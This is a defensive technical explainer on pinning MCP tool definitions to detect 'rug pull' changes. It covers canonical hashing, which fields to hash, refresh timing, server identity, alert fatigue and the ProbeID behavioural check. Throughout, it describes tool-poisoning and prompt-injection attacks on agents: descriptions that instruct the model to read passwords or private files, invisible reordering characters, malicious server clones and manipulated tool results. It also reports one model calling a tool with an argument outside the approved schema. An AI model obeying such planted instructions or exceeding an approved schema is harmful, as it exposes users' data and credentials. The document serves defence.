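Pinning does not prove that the approved text was safe. If a user approves a poisoned description, it will match its pin on every later check. The developer jkelly-dev1 makes the same distinction between "unchanged" and "safe" in *hardened-mcp-server*, and keeps the code that looks for suspicious content separate from the code that compares digests. The comparison is exact and the search for suspicious content is guesswork, so a single verdict combining them would be hard to act on.

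### One new sentence in the weather tool

Suppose a pin covers the name, description and input schema of the `get_weather` tool from the first section. The canonical form puts the keys of every object in alphabetical order and removes the spaces and line breaks between them:

```json
{"description":"Get the current weather for a place.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"location":{"description":"City or postcode","type":"string"}},"required":["location"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
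```

The client computes the digest of this line, h1, and stores it when the user approves the tool. Later the server's developer adds a sentence to the description. The client fetches the list again and produces a new canonical form:

```json
{"description":"Get the current weather for a place. If the user names no city, call get_location first.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"location":{"description":"City or postcode","type":"string"}},"required":["location"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
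```

The digest of this line is h2. Since h1 ≠ h2, the client classifies the tool as changed and withholds it, even though its name and arguments are the same.

The new sentence here is harmless, but the client would have reached the same result by the same steps if the sentence had been an instruction to read the user's saved passwords. Someone still has to read the new sentence to tell whether it is harmful, because a good hash function gives an unrelated digest after even a one-letter edit, so the size of the difference between h1 and h2 doesn't help.

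Now suppose that the developer had left the text alone, but an update to the server's software caused it to send the fields in a different order:

```json
{"name":"get_weather","inputSchema":{"type":"object","required":["location"],"properties":{"location":{"type":"string","description":"City or postcode"}}},"description":"Get the current weather for a place."}
```

In JSON, the order of an object's keys has no meaning, so this is the same definition. A client that hashed the message exactly as it arrived would get a third digest and raise a false alarm. Here the client sorts the keys before hashing, which reproduces the first canonical form exactly. The digest is therefore h1, and the client treats the tool as unchanged.

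### What a canonical form can safely ignore

Key order is the simplest case. Lists are harder because their order sometimes matters. The Vercel AI SDK sorts keys but keeps lists in their original order. If a server listed the same required arguments in a different order, the digest would change even though the tool accepted the same input.

jkelly-dev1 tested how far this tidying can go. The project applied eight hostile and three harmless changes to a set of five tools, then checked 20 pinning policies, each combining one choice of fields with one way of producing the canonical form. The harmless changes were a new key order, an equivalent rewrite of a schema that used shared definitions, and a different arrangement of white space.

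Hashing the whole definition as received raised a false alarm for each of the three harmless changes. Sorting keys removed one alarm, and replacing each internal reference in a schema with the part it refers to removed another. Neither step caused the pin to miss a hostile change, so jkelly-dev1 recommends both.

Removing the third alarm required "text folding", which collapses white space, deletes invisible characters and converts some unusual letters to their standard forms. But folding made the pin miss one of the hostile changes. That change added invisible characters that alter the order in which a screen displays text, so a user would see a different sentence from the one the model receives. Folding deleted those characters before hashing, so the digest stayed the same. Folding also does not unify look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", though people sometimes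 expect it to.

Sorting hides changes in order, which an attacker could in principle exploit. A host may pass arguments and tools to the model in the order the server sent them, and models tend to favour tools in certain positions in a list. An attacker could therefore gain a little from reordering, but reordering can't add an instruction, so ignoring it seems reasonable in exchange for fewer alarms.

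### Which fields to hash

A pin protects only the fields that go into the hash. If the hash covers only what the user saw on the approval screen, an attacker can change the other fields without changing the digest.

| Hostile change | Smallest set of fields that reveals it |
|---|---|
| New wording in the description | Name and description |
| Invisible characters that reorder the description on screen | Name and description, if the client does not fold text |
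| A marker that copies an argument into a web header | All fields that the protocol defines |
| A looser input schema with a new argument for a web address | All fields that the protocol defines |
| A changed annotation that marks the tool as read-only | All fields that the protocol defines |
| A misleading display title | All fields that the protocol defines |
| An instruction in a non-standard field | The whole definition as received |
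| An edit to part of the schema stored on another website | None |

A pin on the name alone caught none of the eight changes. Adding the description caught two, hashing every field the protocol defines caught six, and hashing the whole definition caught seven. The project's headline figure for a pin on the name and description is one in eight, because that figure assumes text folding. No choice of fields could catch the eighth change, because the definition contained only a link to the edited text and the link stayed the same.

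These numbers come from one person's learning project. jkelly-dev1 chose the eight changes and notes that the rates are exact for this set, not estimates for real attacks. Most published attacks changed the description, so any pin that includes the description would catch them. The project is better evidence for the ranking than for the rates. The ranking follows from the design, because adding a field to a hash can reveal more changes but can't hide any.

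The less familiar fields matter too. For example, the July 2026 revision lets a server mark an argument with `x-mcp-header`, and the client then copies its value into a header of the web request, where proxies and other equipment that handle the request can read it. If a server adds the marker to an argument that holds an access token, the token becomes visible to more machines, even though the description and list of arguments stay the same.

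Annotations and output schemas also belong in the hash. A false read-only label can suppress a confirmation prompt, and an output schema can contain free text that a host may show to the model.

The company that runs the model partly determines the host's choice. jkelly-dev1 found that Anthropic's main programming interface accepts only a tool's name, description and input schema, and returns an error for anything else, so a host must either drop the other fields or copy them into the description. OpenAI's Responses interface accepted an unknown field without indicating whether the model received it.

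A server can also send general instructions for using its tools. These instructions are not part of any tool definition, so a client that hashes only the definitions will miss changes to them. The Trail of Bits tool also compares these instructions and blocks the whole server if they change.

### Do the extra fields affect the model?

jkelly-dev1 also tested whether five of the changes that a description-only pin misses would alter a model's behaviour. The test used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-terra, with six trials of each original definition and six of each changed one, or 120 calls in total. Most changes had no measurable effect. A misleading title did not attract either model to the wrong tool, and neither model obeyed an instruction in a non-standard field to suppress confirmation prompts.

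The looser input schema was the exception. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in all six trials. GPT-5.6-terra called the tool in all six and included an argument that the approved schema did not contain. It never filled in the new argument for the attacker's web address, so the project's summary overstates the result when it says that one model refused a data theft that the other carried out. The result still shows that a changed schema can alter what an agent sends, and that developers can't count on every model to refuse.

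Six trials per setting could easily miss a small effect, and Shaikh and Montaruli's larger study did find models that followed instructions in annotations. Hashing an extra field takes almost no compute, so the main argument against it is the number of additional alerts. Of the 2,004 changed definitions in the packages that Ameur and colleagues studied, 1,197 had a new input schema. A pin on the description alone would have detected only those of the 1,197 whose description also changed.

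It is harder to decide whether the hash should cover non-standard fields. The official Python SDK discards unknown top-level fields when it reads a definition, so a client that hashes the parsed definition will miss a planted field. jkelly-dev1 treats this as a gap, but the field never reaches the model if the host also builds the model's context from the parsed definition. The client should hash the same data that the host later uses.

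### When to compare

A client can detect a changed definition only when it fetches the tool list again. The server uses the `ttlMs` field to set how long the client may reuse the old list. In the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, this field defaults to 0, which makes a list out of date immediately, but an operator can set a much longer time. According to jkelly-dev1, the SDK caps the time at 24 hours.

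jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that behaves honestly until the user approves its tools and then changes one. The client was due to make 12 calls, 30 seconds apart, and the server allowed it to reuse each list for five minutes.

| How long the client reuses a list | Lists fetched | Calls that would go to the changed tool | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the server allows | 2 | 9 | 300 seconds |
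| At most 60 seconds | 6 | 1 | 60 seconds |
| Not at all | 12 | 0 | 30 seconds |

A client that accepts the server's value therefore lets a potential attacker decide how often it checks. In this simulation, a one-minute limit cuts the calls that would go to the changed tool from nine to one and adds four requests. Fetching the list before every call adds ten requests.

During those five minutes, the model is still working from the old, approved definition, so no poisoned text has reached it. But the program behind the tool, which is now receiving the agent's calls, may have changed. Comparing every new list with the pinned definitions before the model receives it is enough to stop poisoned descriptions. More frequent checks give an earlier warning that something about the server has changed.

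The server's own change notice is an unreliable trigger for the comparison. According to Trail of Bits' guide *mcp-context-protector*, the company's tool compares definitions when a connection begins and when the server sends a change notice. A server that changed its tools during a long connection without sending a notice would not trigger a comparison. To protect the model, the company's tool would then have to pass it the list already checked rather than a fresh one.

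### How to identify the server

Tools on different servers can have the same name, so a client has to store each pin under a server identifier as well as a tool name. The name a server reports for itself is a poor identifier. The Model Context Protocol's Python reference describes that name as unverified and suitable only for display, logging and debugging.

jkelly-dev1 demonstrated the problem with two servers. The user had approved a tool on one, and the other server used the same name and offered an identical definition. When the client filed pins under the server's name, the impostor's tool matched and inherited the approval. When the client filed them under the command that started the server, the impostor's tool had no pin and needed approval. Hashing more fields could not have helped, since the two definitions were the same in every byte.

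A safer identity comes from the user's own configuration, which gives the launch command for a local program or the web address for a remote server. Trail of Bits uses these and ignores the label that the user gives the server in the host's settings. This avoids the mistake in CVE-2025-54136, where Cursor tied an approval to the label, so the approval still applied after the command changed.

The match must be exact, so any edit to the command makes mcp-context-protector treat the server as new. A user who includes a version number in the command must therefore review the whole server after each upgrade. A remote server that moves to another address also counts as new.

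A launch command identifies a program's location, not its contents, so the server keeps its identity and its pins when an update replaces the program in the same place. The client can then compare the updated server's definitions with the approved ones, which pinning requires. A company that wants a stricter check could also hash the program file.

### Tool lists that no longer depend on the connection

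Before July 2026, a server could legitimately send different tool lists over different connections, or change the list during a connection. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that at first offers only a tool for connecting to a database, then adds tools for running queries once the agent has called that tool.

This made pinning awkward. A client that pinned definitions at the start of the connection would classify the query tools as added and withhold them, although the server was working as designed. A list from one connection also might not be a fair basis for comparison with the next. Session length varied between applications too. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one for as long as they were running.

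The new revision removes sessions from the protocol. A tool list may still change over time, but it must not vary by connection or change as a side effect of another request. The database server now has to list its query tools from the start and return an error if the agent calls them before connecting.

This lets a client keep one set of pins for a server and use it for every connection, including those opened by helper agents. It also rules out one innocent explanation for a mismatch. If a new tool appears mid-conversation, the developer has released a change, the user's permissions have changed, or the server is breaking the rule.

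A server's tool list may still depend on the user's credentials. A company that shares pins among its staff should therefore store them by access level as well as by server, or it will get alerts when the list differs only because a different user logged in.

A hostile operator can ignore the rule and poison the tool list for selected users only. A single client can't detect that other users receive a different list, because it can compare only the lists it has received itself. But the client would catch the switch if its user had approved the clean version first.

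According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, servers should also return their tools in a consistent order to make caching more efficient. This does little for pinning, because a client that stores each pin by tool name does not depend on the order.

### How existing software implements pinning

Developers have built pinning into security scanners, libraries for writing agents, and wrappers around servers. According to the documentation, these implementations cover quite different things.

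| Software | What it compares | When it compares |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-context-protector | Server instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas | When it connects, and after a change notice |
| mcp-scan | Hashes of tools, including their descriptions | When somebody runs a scan |
| AI SDK functions | Descriptions, input schemas and titles | When the developer's own code calls them |
| mcp-to-ai-sdk | Nothing, because the model uses a saved copy | Never while the agent is running |
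| mcpseal | Tool names, descriptions and input schemas | Each time it passes definitions to the client |

mcp-context-protector comes closest to the full algorithm. It runs between the host and the server, and to the host it looks like an ordinary MCP server, so it works with any MCP application. When a user adds a server, it blocks every tool and forwards no descriptions. The user then reviews the server's instructions, tool descriptions and argument descriptions in a separate command-line program, which makes hidden terminal control codes visible. After approval, the tool saves the full configuration in a file. Going by its guide, it does not compare annotations, titles or output schemas, so it would probably miss a destructive tool relabelled as read-only.

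The documentation is inconsistent about what the tool blocks after a change. In the announcement, Trail of Bits describes blocking only the new or altered tools, unless the server's instructions have changed. The guide describes blocking the server's tool calls until the user approves the new configuration.

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that pins installed tools by hashing them, so that users can detect changes to their descriptions. According to its documentation, *MCP-Scan*, the scanner also looks for suspicious wording and can monitor MCP traffic continuously through a proxy. Trail of Bits objects that a one-time scan can't detect an attack that arrives in a later update. Scanning again would reveal the change, but an agent may have used the new description in the meantime. An early release of the scanner's successor, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, also lists rug-pull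 detection by hashing as a feature.

Vercel's release note *ai@7.0.19* introduces two AI SDK functions for detecting changes in tool definitions. `fingerprintTools` returns a digest for each tool, and `detectToolDrift` compares two sets of digests and reports which tools are new, missing or different. The code shown on Socket sorts keys, applies SHA-256 and leaves out annotations and output schemas. It identifies each digest only by tool name, so an application with several servers has to keep a separate set for each server. The developer also has to store the approved digests and decide how to respond to a mismatch.

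Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* also presents mcp-to-ai-sdk, which avoids the comparison by downloading a server's tool definitions once and writing them into the application's source code. The model receives the saved definitions, but the agent still calls the original server. A new description can reach the model only if a developer downloads it and the team accepts the change in code review. Developers can also delete tools they don't need, which saves money with large servers because model providers charge by the token, a unit of text. Vercel says the definitions of GitHub's server take up about 50,000 tokens.

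Vercel claims that this prevents prompt injection through tool descriptions. It does protect against later changes to a description, but if the description was already poisoned when the developer downloaded it, the poisoned text is saved in the source code. The method also gives no warning when the server changes, so the saved definition can gradually stop matching what the tool does. The first sign may be a call that fails or, worse, one that succeeds but does something new.

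Other projects store the pins with the source code. mcpseal writes its hashes to a file there, much as programmers record the exact versions of the packages they use. A proxy checks every definition against this file and can show the old and new descriptions when they differ. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a similar file that also covers the prompts and documents a server offers. With a shared file, one person can review a definition for the whole team, and the file's history records who approved each version.

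## What should happen when a pinned definition changes?

A mismatched digest doesn't show whether a change is hostile, so how well pinning protects the user depends on what the client does next. If the client only logs the mismatch, a poisoned description reaches the model just as it would without a pin.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | If the change is harmless | If the change is hostile |
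|---|---|---|
| Log it | Nobody is interrupted | The model receives the poisoned text, and the log helps only a later investigation |
| Warn and continue | The user reads or dismisses a message | The model receives the poisoned text and may act before the user reacts |
| Block the changed tool | The agent loses one tool until somebody approves it | The poisoned text stays out, but the agent can still use the server's other tools |
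| Block the whole server | The agent loses all of the server's tools | The poisoned text stays out, and the agent sends the server nothing more |
| Keep using the old definition | The tool works normally unless its behaviour has changed | The poisoned text stays out, but the agent still sends data to a hostile server |

mcpproxy, a program that sits between an agent and its servers, blocks individual tools. According to mcpproxy's *MCPX_QUARANTINE_TOOL_CHANGED*, a tool whose description or schema has changed will not run until the user approves it again. This works well if somebody is at the keyboard, but an agent running overnight could be stuck until morning.

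A trivial change may also be enough to block a tool. The example in *MCP drift detection*, from the documentation for the ai-tool-guard software library, is a database tool that gains an `orderBy` field, which presumably lets the caller sort the results. The suggested responses include blocking the tool, alerting the security team and taking the whole service out of use.

An agent may also work around a blocked tool, for example by running a command itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that finding another way is often desirable. But it can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action itself, not just to one way of doing it.

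Blocking the whole server makes more sense when there is other evidence of an attack. If somebody has taken over the server, an unchanged definition doesn't make a tool safe, because the attacker receives whatever the agent sends to it. For ordinary updates, blocking the whole server is usually excessive, though it differs less from blocking only the changed tools when an update changes most of them.

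Keeping the old definition avoids the interruption, but the definition may no longer match the server, as with Vercel's saved copies. Suppose the weather tool's approved description specifies Fahrenheit, and an update switches the server to Celsius. A model with the old description would receive "22" and could tell the user that New York is below freezing.

Blocking the changed tool and withholding its new text from the model seems the best default. This keeps a poisoned description from reaching the model and leaves the rest of the agent working. The main drawback is that a person has to review every change, so frequent changes mean more work.

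### How many alerts to expect

Nobody has measured how often live tool definitions change each month, so Bharti's 30-day rates for registry entries have to serve as a proxy. Those rates are 3.3% for a new description and 11.9% for any change.

If each server has a probability p of changing in a month, and servers change independently, the chance of at least one alert from 20 servers is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰:

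- With p = 3.3%, it is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%.
- With p = 11.9%, it is 1 − 0.881²⁰, or about 92%.

A user with 20 servers would therefore get an alert in about half of months at the lower rate and in nearly every month at the higher one.

Changes to different servers aren't fully independent. Bharti found that ten publishers made 17.7% of all changes, so a user with several servers from one publisher may get alerts in bunches. Bunching lowers the chance of at least one alert in a given month without reducing the total number of alerts. A user with one of the few very active servers could also see alerts constantly.

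The calculation also counts each server at most once a month. Bharti counted every description change in the live registry, including repeated changes and changes to new servers, and found 2.04 per 1,000 entries per day. At that rate, 20 servers would have about 1.2 changes a month. A client that raises a separate alert for each changed tool could produce many more alerts than that, since the popular servers that Ameur and colleagues studied averaged about eight changed tools per update.

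### How rarely an alert would mean an attack

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert signals an attack:

P(hostile | alert) = P(alert | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(alert)

Here, P(hostile) is the share of all changes that are hostile. A pin raises an alert for every change in the fields it covers, so for those changes P(alert | hostile) and P(alert) are both 1. The chance that a flagged change is hostile is therefore still P(hostile), so the alert doesn't help the reviewer tell an attack from an update.

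The share of hostile changes is unknown, so the table below uses three assumed values. The middle column uses the lower rate of change, at which a user with 20 servers would see an average of 0.66 changed servers a month. The last column assumes the client also has a text filter that flags 80% of hostile changes and 5% of harmless ones, rates invented for illustration.

| Assumed share of changes that are hostile | Average time between attacks for one user | Share of filtered alerts that are hostile |
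|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13 years | 1 in 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 126 years | 1 in 63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,263 years | 1 in 626 |

If 1 change in 1,000 is hostile, a user could review alerts for an entire career without seeing an attack. Even a fairly good filter would miss a fifth of the attacks, and 62 of every 63 changes it flagged would be harmless.

Reviewing the alerts could still be worthwhile. At a minute each, 1,000 alerts take about 17 hours, which is little time to spend if it stops the theft of a company's credentials. But this assumes that the reviewer reads the thousandth alert as carefully as the first.

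### What people do when an SSH key changes

SSH users have faced a similar decision for decades. When a server's key changes, OpenSSH displays a warning and won't connect until the user corrects the saved key, as *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (2022) describes.

A warning that an SSH host key has changed often has an innocent cause. Aalto Scientific Computing's *Triton v3 SSH host key warnings* told users of a university computing cluster that many of them would see this warning after an upgrade. The message mentions that someone could be eavesdropping, but also that the key may just have changed.

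Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, wanted to test whether people would notice a false key whose digest looked similar to the real one. To get a baseline, he asked support staff at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many users had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed over the past several years. The staff couldn't recall or find a record of a single case. Gutmann dropped the experiment because people who didn't check completely different digests could hardly do worse with similar ones.

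This evidence comes from memory and support records at two organisations, not a controlled study. Gutmann doesn't report how many keys changed, and some users may have asked a colleague instead of support staff. Still, if checking had been common, support staff would probably have heard about it.

The comparison with tool definitions is imperfect because people can read a changed description but not a changed key. But someone whose agent has just lost a tool, like Gutmann's users, has to stop what they are doing to investigate a change that is probably harmless.

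### What people do with browser warnings

Browsers show a warning when they can't verify a website's certificate, the file that proves its identity. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. They continued past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in either browser.

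Repetition may explain part of the gap. Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Users also paid less attention to frequent warnings. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56.0% of the warnings. Users continued past it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and decided faster. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate is more surprising because the site used to work. That makes it the closer parallel to a changed tool definition.

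These figures don't measure how often people made a mistake, because the researchers couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms. Someone who continues to a site with a badly configured certificate may be right to do so, just as someone who approves a reworded tool description usually will be. The malware warnings were almost always correct, and users heeded most of them. This suggests that people respond to how reliable a warning has been, so they may ignore alerts about changed tool definitions, since the changes are almost always harmless.

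### How people judge requests from agents

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring mistaken approvals. In the study, 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent. Each saw one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
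|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but participants took about twice as long and reported a higher workload. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

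The volunteers judged actions rather than changes to definitions, and half of what they saw was malicious. A real reviewer who sees one attack in hundreds of alerts would probably be less careful. But the artificial setting could also have made the volunteers less careful than they would be in real use. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning.

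Real-world use of agents also suggests that people tire of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. The reports can't show how common this is among users whose files weren't damaged. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust.

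### Making the second approval count

A reviewer needs to see the old and new text in full. mcpproxy displays them side by side. *Tool change notifications*, from the documentation for MintMCP, a service that manages a company's tool servers, describes comparisons that mark individual changed characters.

The approval screen should show the old and new definitions side by side. In Akhawe and Felt's study, users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's technical details. Requiring more clicks to approve a change probably won't help, since 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to bypass a warning also made the third.

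A long list of changes tempts users to approve them all without reading each one. According to mcpproxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine*, one command can approve every new or changed tool on a server. This is convenient when an update adds the same argument to 37 tools, but if one of them also has a poisoned description, the command approves it unread.

Version numbers can help sort the alerts. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a guide for security teams, recommends sending a change to an ordinary review queue if it comes with a new version, and reviewing it immediately if the version stays the same. This rule would have escalated the WhatsApp attack, in which the version could stay the same. But an attacker can raise the version number to avoid immediate review, and an honest operator may edit a remote server without changing the version.

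A match between the new text and the definition in the publisher's official release would be stronger evidence than a version number, provided the published copy is up to date. SSH administrators can similarly publish key digests in the internet's domain name records for clients to check automatically. In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer found 3,267 German subdomains with such records and a reachable SSH server, and for 437 of them the published digest didn't match the server's key. They then notified 518 domain owners about faulty or unprotected records, but only 27% fixed the problem. Even a definition that matches the official release could come from an attacker who controls the publisher's account.

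Sending changes to an administrator takes the decision away from the person trying to finish a task, and one review can serve everyone who uses the server. But the administrator may not know what a particular tool is for, and has more changes to read. At Bharti's rate, a company with 500 different servers would see about one changed description a day. The settings also determine whether the administrator reviews a tool before it is enabled. In MintMCP, a company can require manual approval for new tools, or enable them immediately and send an alert.

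Administrators can also tell users about planned changes. Tectia's *Notifying the Users of Host Key Changes*, guidance from an SSH software vendor, recommends sending the new key's digest through a separate secure channel, such as a digitally signed email, because users may not know how to respond to the changed-key warning. A server's publisher could announce new tool definitions in the same way.

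Reviewers can use the content of changes to decide which to check first. A new argument for a web address deserves more attention than one for sort order, because it may create a new way to send data out. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the 2,004 changed definitions in their sample gave an argument more control over what a tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. Reviewing those 76 first would prioritize less than 4% of the changes, though some of the most dangerous changes affect only the description.

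trackr.live suggests checking descriptions for commands aimed at the model, mentions of files that hold credentials, and steps the model must take "before" using a tool. It recommends using these signs only to make an existing alert more urgent, because honest descriptions contain similar language and would cause many false alarms. A description with none of these signs should still wait for approval, because attackers could word theirs to avoid the signs if approval were automatic.

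Some alerts don't need to reach a reviewer. According to trackr.live, the most common reason security teams switch off this kind of detection is noise from servers their own developers are still building. It recommends turning the alert off for those servers and recording their changes separately. It gives no figures, but the advice fits Akhawe and Felt's finding that people pay less attention to the warnings they see most often.

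## What does a pin fail to detect?

An attack gets past a pin if the approved definition was already hostile, if the attacker changes something other than the definition, or if a person approves a hostile change.

### A definition that was poisoned from the start

Suppose a user installs Invariant Labs' addition tool, whose description already contains the instruction to read private files, and approves it without reading the description to the end. The poisoned text then becomes the pin, and every later check finds a match.

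The pin could interfere with a repair. If an honest publisher discovers the poisoned text and restores a clean version, the client will classify the clean version as changed. A client that responds to changes by keeping the old definition would continue giving the model the poisoned one.

The defence therefore has to come before the first approval. In code comments that Socket displays, Vercel advises developers to record their baseline at first connection, after a person has reviewed the definitions. The review screen should expose hidden text. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a system for tracking threats to MCP, lists look-alike letters and zero-width characters among the ways to hide instructions from human reviewers. An automatic scan can also catch suspicious wording that attackers haven't disguised.

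### An impostor that connects first

Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a malicious copy of a server that lets an AI assistant look up sleep and other health data from an Oura ring. Attackers copied the genuine server's code and used several GitHub accounts, which Straiker considers fake, to make the copy look popular. They then submitted it to a public catalogue called MCP Market, where it was listed among harmless alternatives, according to The Hacker News (2026). The download contained an extra script that installed a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

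A user who found this copy first would have pinned the impostor's definitions. Straiker reports that the visible source code matched the original, so the definitions probably matched too, and comparing them would not have exposed the copy. Straiker, which sells protection against such servers, says the campaign exposed thousands of developers but doesn't say how many installed the malware.

Proof of the publisher's identity could stop this attack. A user can get some assurance of that identity by following a link from the original author's page instead of searching a catalogue. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that an agent's software authenticate a server as part of admitting it. Proof of identity helps only if somebody has decided which publisher to expect, because an impostor can also prove its own identity.

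### New behaviour behind the same definition

The `postmark-mcp` update that secretly copied users' emails changed the server's code but not its tool definitions. Shen and colleagues list other changes that can happen without changing the interface, including a compromised software library and a series of small edits that each look harmless.

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on servers that returned accurate results for the first few calls and then false or incomplete ones, without changing their tool definitions. In one attack, the agent asked for data about one company's shares and received genuine data about another's. Across 360 tasks and six models, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received a manipulated result.

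False data worked far better than attempts to steal secrets. Swapping one subject, such as a company, for another succeeded 90.6% of the time on average, while requests for secrets such as private keys succeeded at most 11.4% of the time with any model. This makes sense, because a wrong share price is harder to spot than a suspicious request for a key. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes the agent less cautious. The success rates alone don't show this, since a wrong share price would be hard to spot on the first call too.

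If a program runs on the user's own machine, a hash of the program and all its libraries would reveal new code. A client can't inspect the code of a remote server, so it can only check whether the tool still behaves as before.

### Hostile text in a tool's results

A documentation tool can keep its approved definition and still return a page with instructions to upload the user's secrets, as in the Context7 flaw. The pin still matches, and the client can't pin results that differ from call to call.

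A client can instead screen each tool result and check what the agent does next. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that does both. A scanner looks for hostile instructions in tool results and adds a warning to the model's context when it finds any. A separate classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, can block a tool call before it runs.

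Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with these protections on. But with the protections off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the test shows little about how much the protections help. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access in Codex, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review turned on.

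### A hostile change that somebody approves

A reviewer who approves a poisoned update makes the poisoned text the new pin.

Anthropic's data suggest such approvals would be common. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, though this could mean most requests are harmless. To measure mistakes, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

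The testers worked in a test environment and risked less than a developer with real code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a poisoned sentence in a long description is probably harder to notice than an openly dangerous command.

Alerts about changed definitions might get more attention if they are rare. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections must be disagreements about the work rather than worries about safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully.

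A check on the agent's actions could limit the damage from a bad approval, because it examines each call even if the user has approved the tool's definition.

### How ProbeID checks behaviour

The main reply to changes behind a fixed definition is to test the tool itself. Chen and colleagues published a method for this, ProbeID, in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. While the tool is still trusted, ProbeID generates test inputs, or *probes*, from the tool's input schema. It sends them to the tool and records the responses, leaving out fields such as timestamps that change every time.
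2. Before an agent uses the tool later, ProbeID selects a secret random sample of the probes. It sends them to every candidate, meaning every tool that could be the trusted one.
3. It scores each response from 0 (identical to the recorded one) to 1 (completely different), and averages the scores for each candidate.
4. It selects the candidate with the lowest average, provided that this average is low enough and clearly below the next one. Otherwise it abstains, and the agent's software can refuse the call or ask the user.

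When a server becomes malicious, ProbeID often has only one candidate, because the changed tool has replaced the trusted one. It then checks only whether the average is low enough.

### How many probes it needs

Chen and colleagues prove that the candidate with the lowest average is a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes, m, satisfies

m > (2/γ²) · ln(2(n + k)/δ)

- n is the number of tools in the catalogue before any impostors arrive.
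- k is the largest number of impostors added to them.
- δ is the acceptable probability of error.
- γ is the margin, the smallest gap between the expected score of a wrong candidate and that of the genuine tool.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over m random probes is off by γ/2 or more is at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). A wrong candidate can come out lowest only if at least one average is off by that much. We get the formula by adding up this bound for all n + k candidates and requiring the total to be at most δ.

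Suppose the genuine tool converts units and returns a number and a unit, and an impostor always gets the number wrong but the unit right. Half of each response differs, so the impostor scores 0.5 and the genuine tool scores 0, which makes γ = 0.5. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is (2/0.25) · ln(20/0.05) = 8 · ln 400 ≈ 47.9, so ProbeID needs 48 probes per candidate.

With 100 candidates instead of ten, the number of probes needed rises only to 67. A smaller margin increases it much more, because the formula divides by γ². If the impostor's responses differed by only 0.1 on average, ProbeID would need 1,199 probes.

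The bound assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that ProbeID must choose one. If ProbeID may abstain, it needs about four times as many probes, or 192 in this example, to guarantee a correct choice with the same probability. With a single candidate, a separate guarantee from Chen and colleagues requires 30 probes to reject a replacement with the same margin.

### What happened when an agent used it

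Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks using servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In the rug-pull runs, they replaced the genuine servers with altered ones with identical tool definitions. They then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find which values were false. They counted a task as tainted if at least one false value reached the agent.

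| Result with the altered servers | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned false values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | None | 102 |
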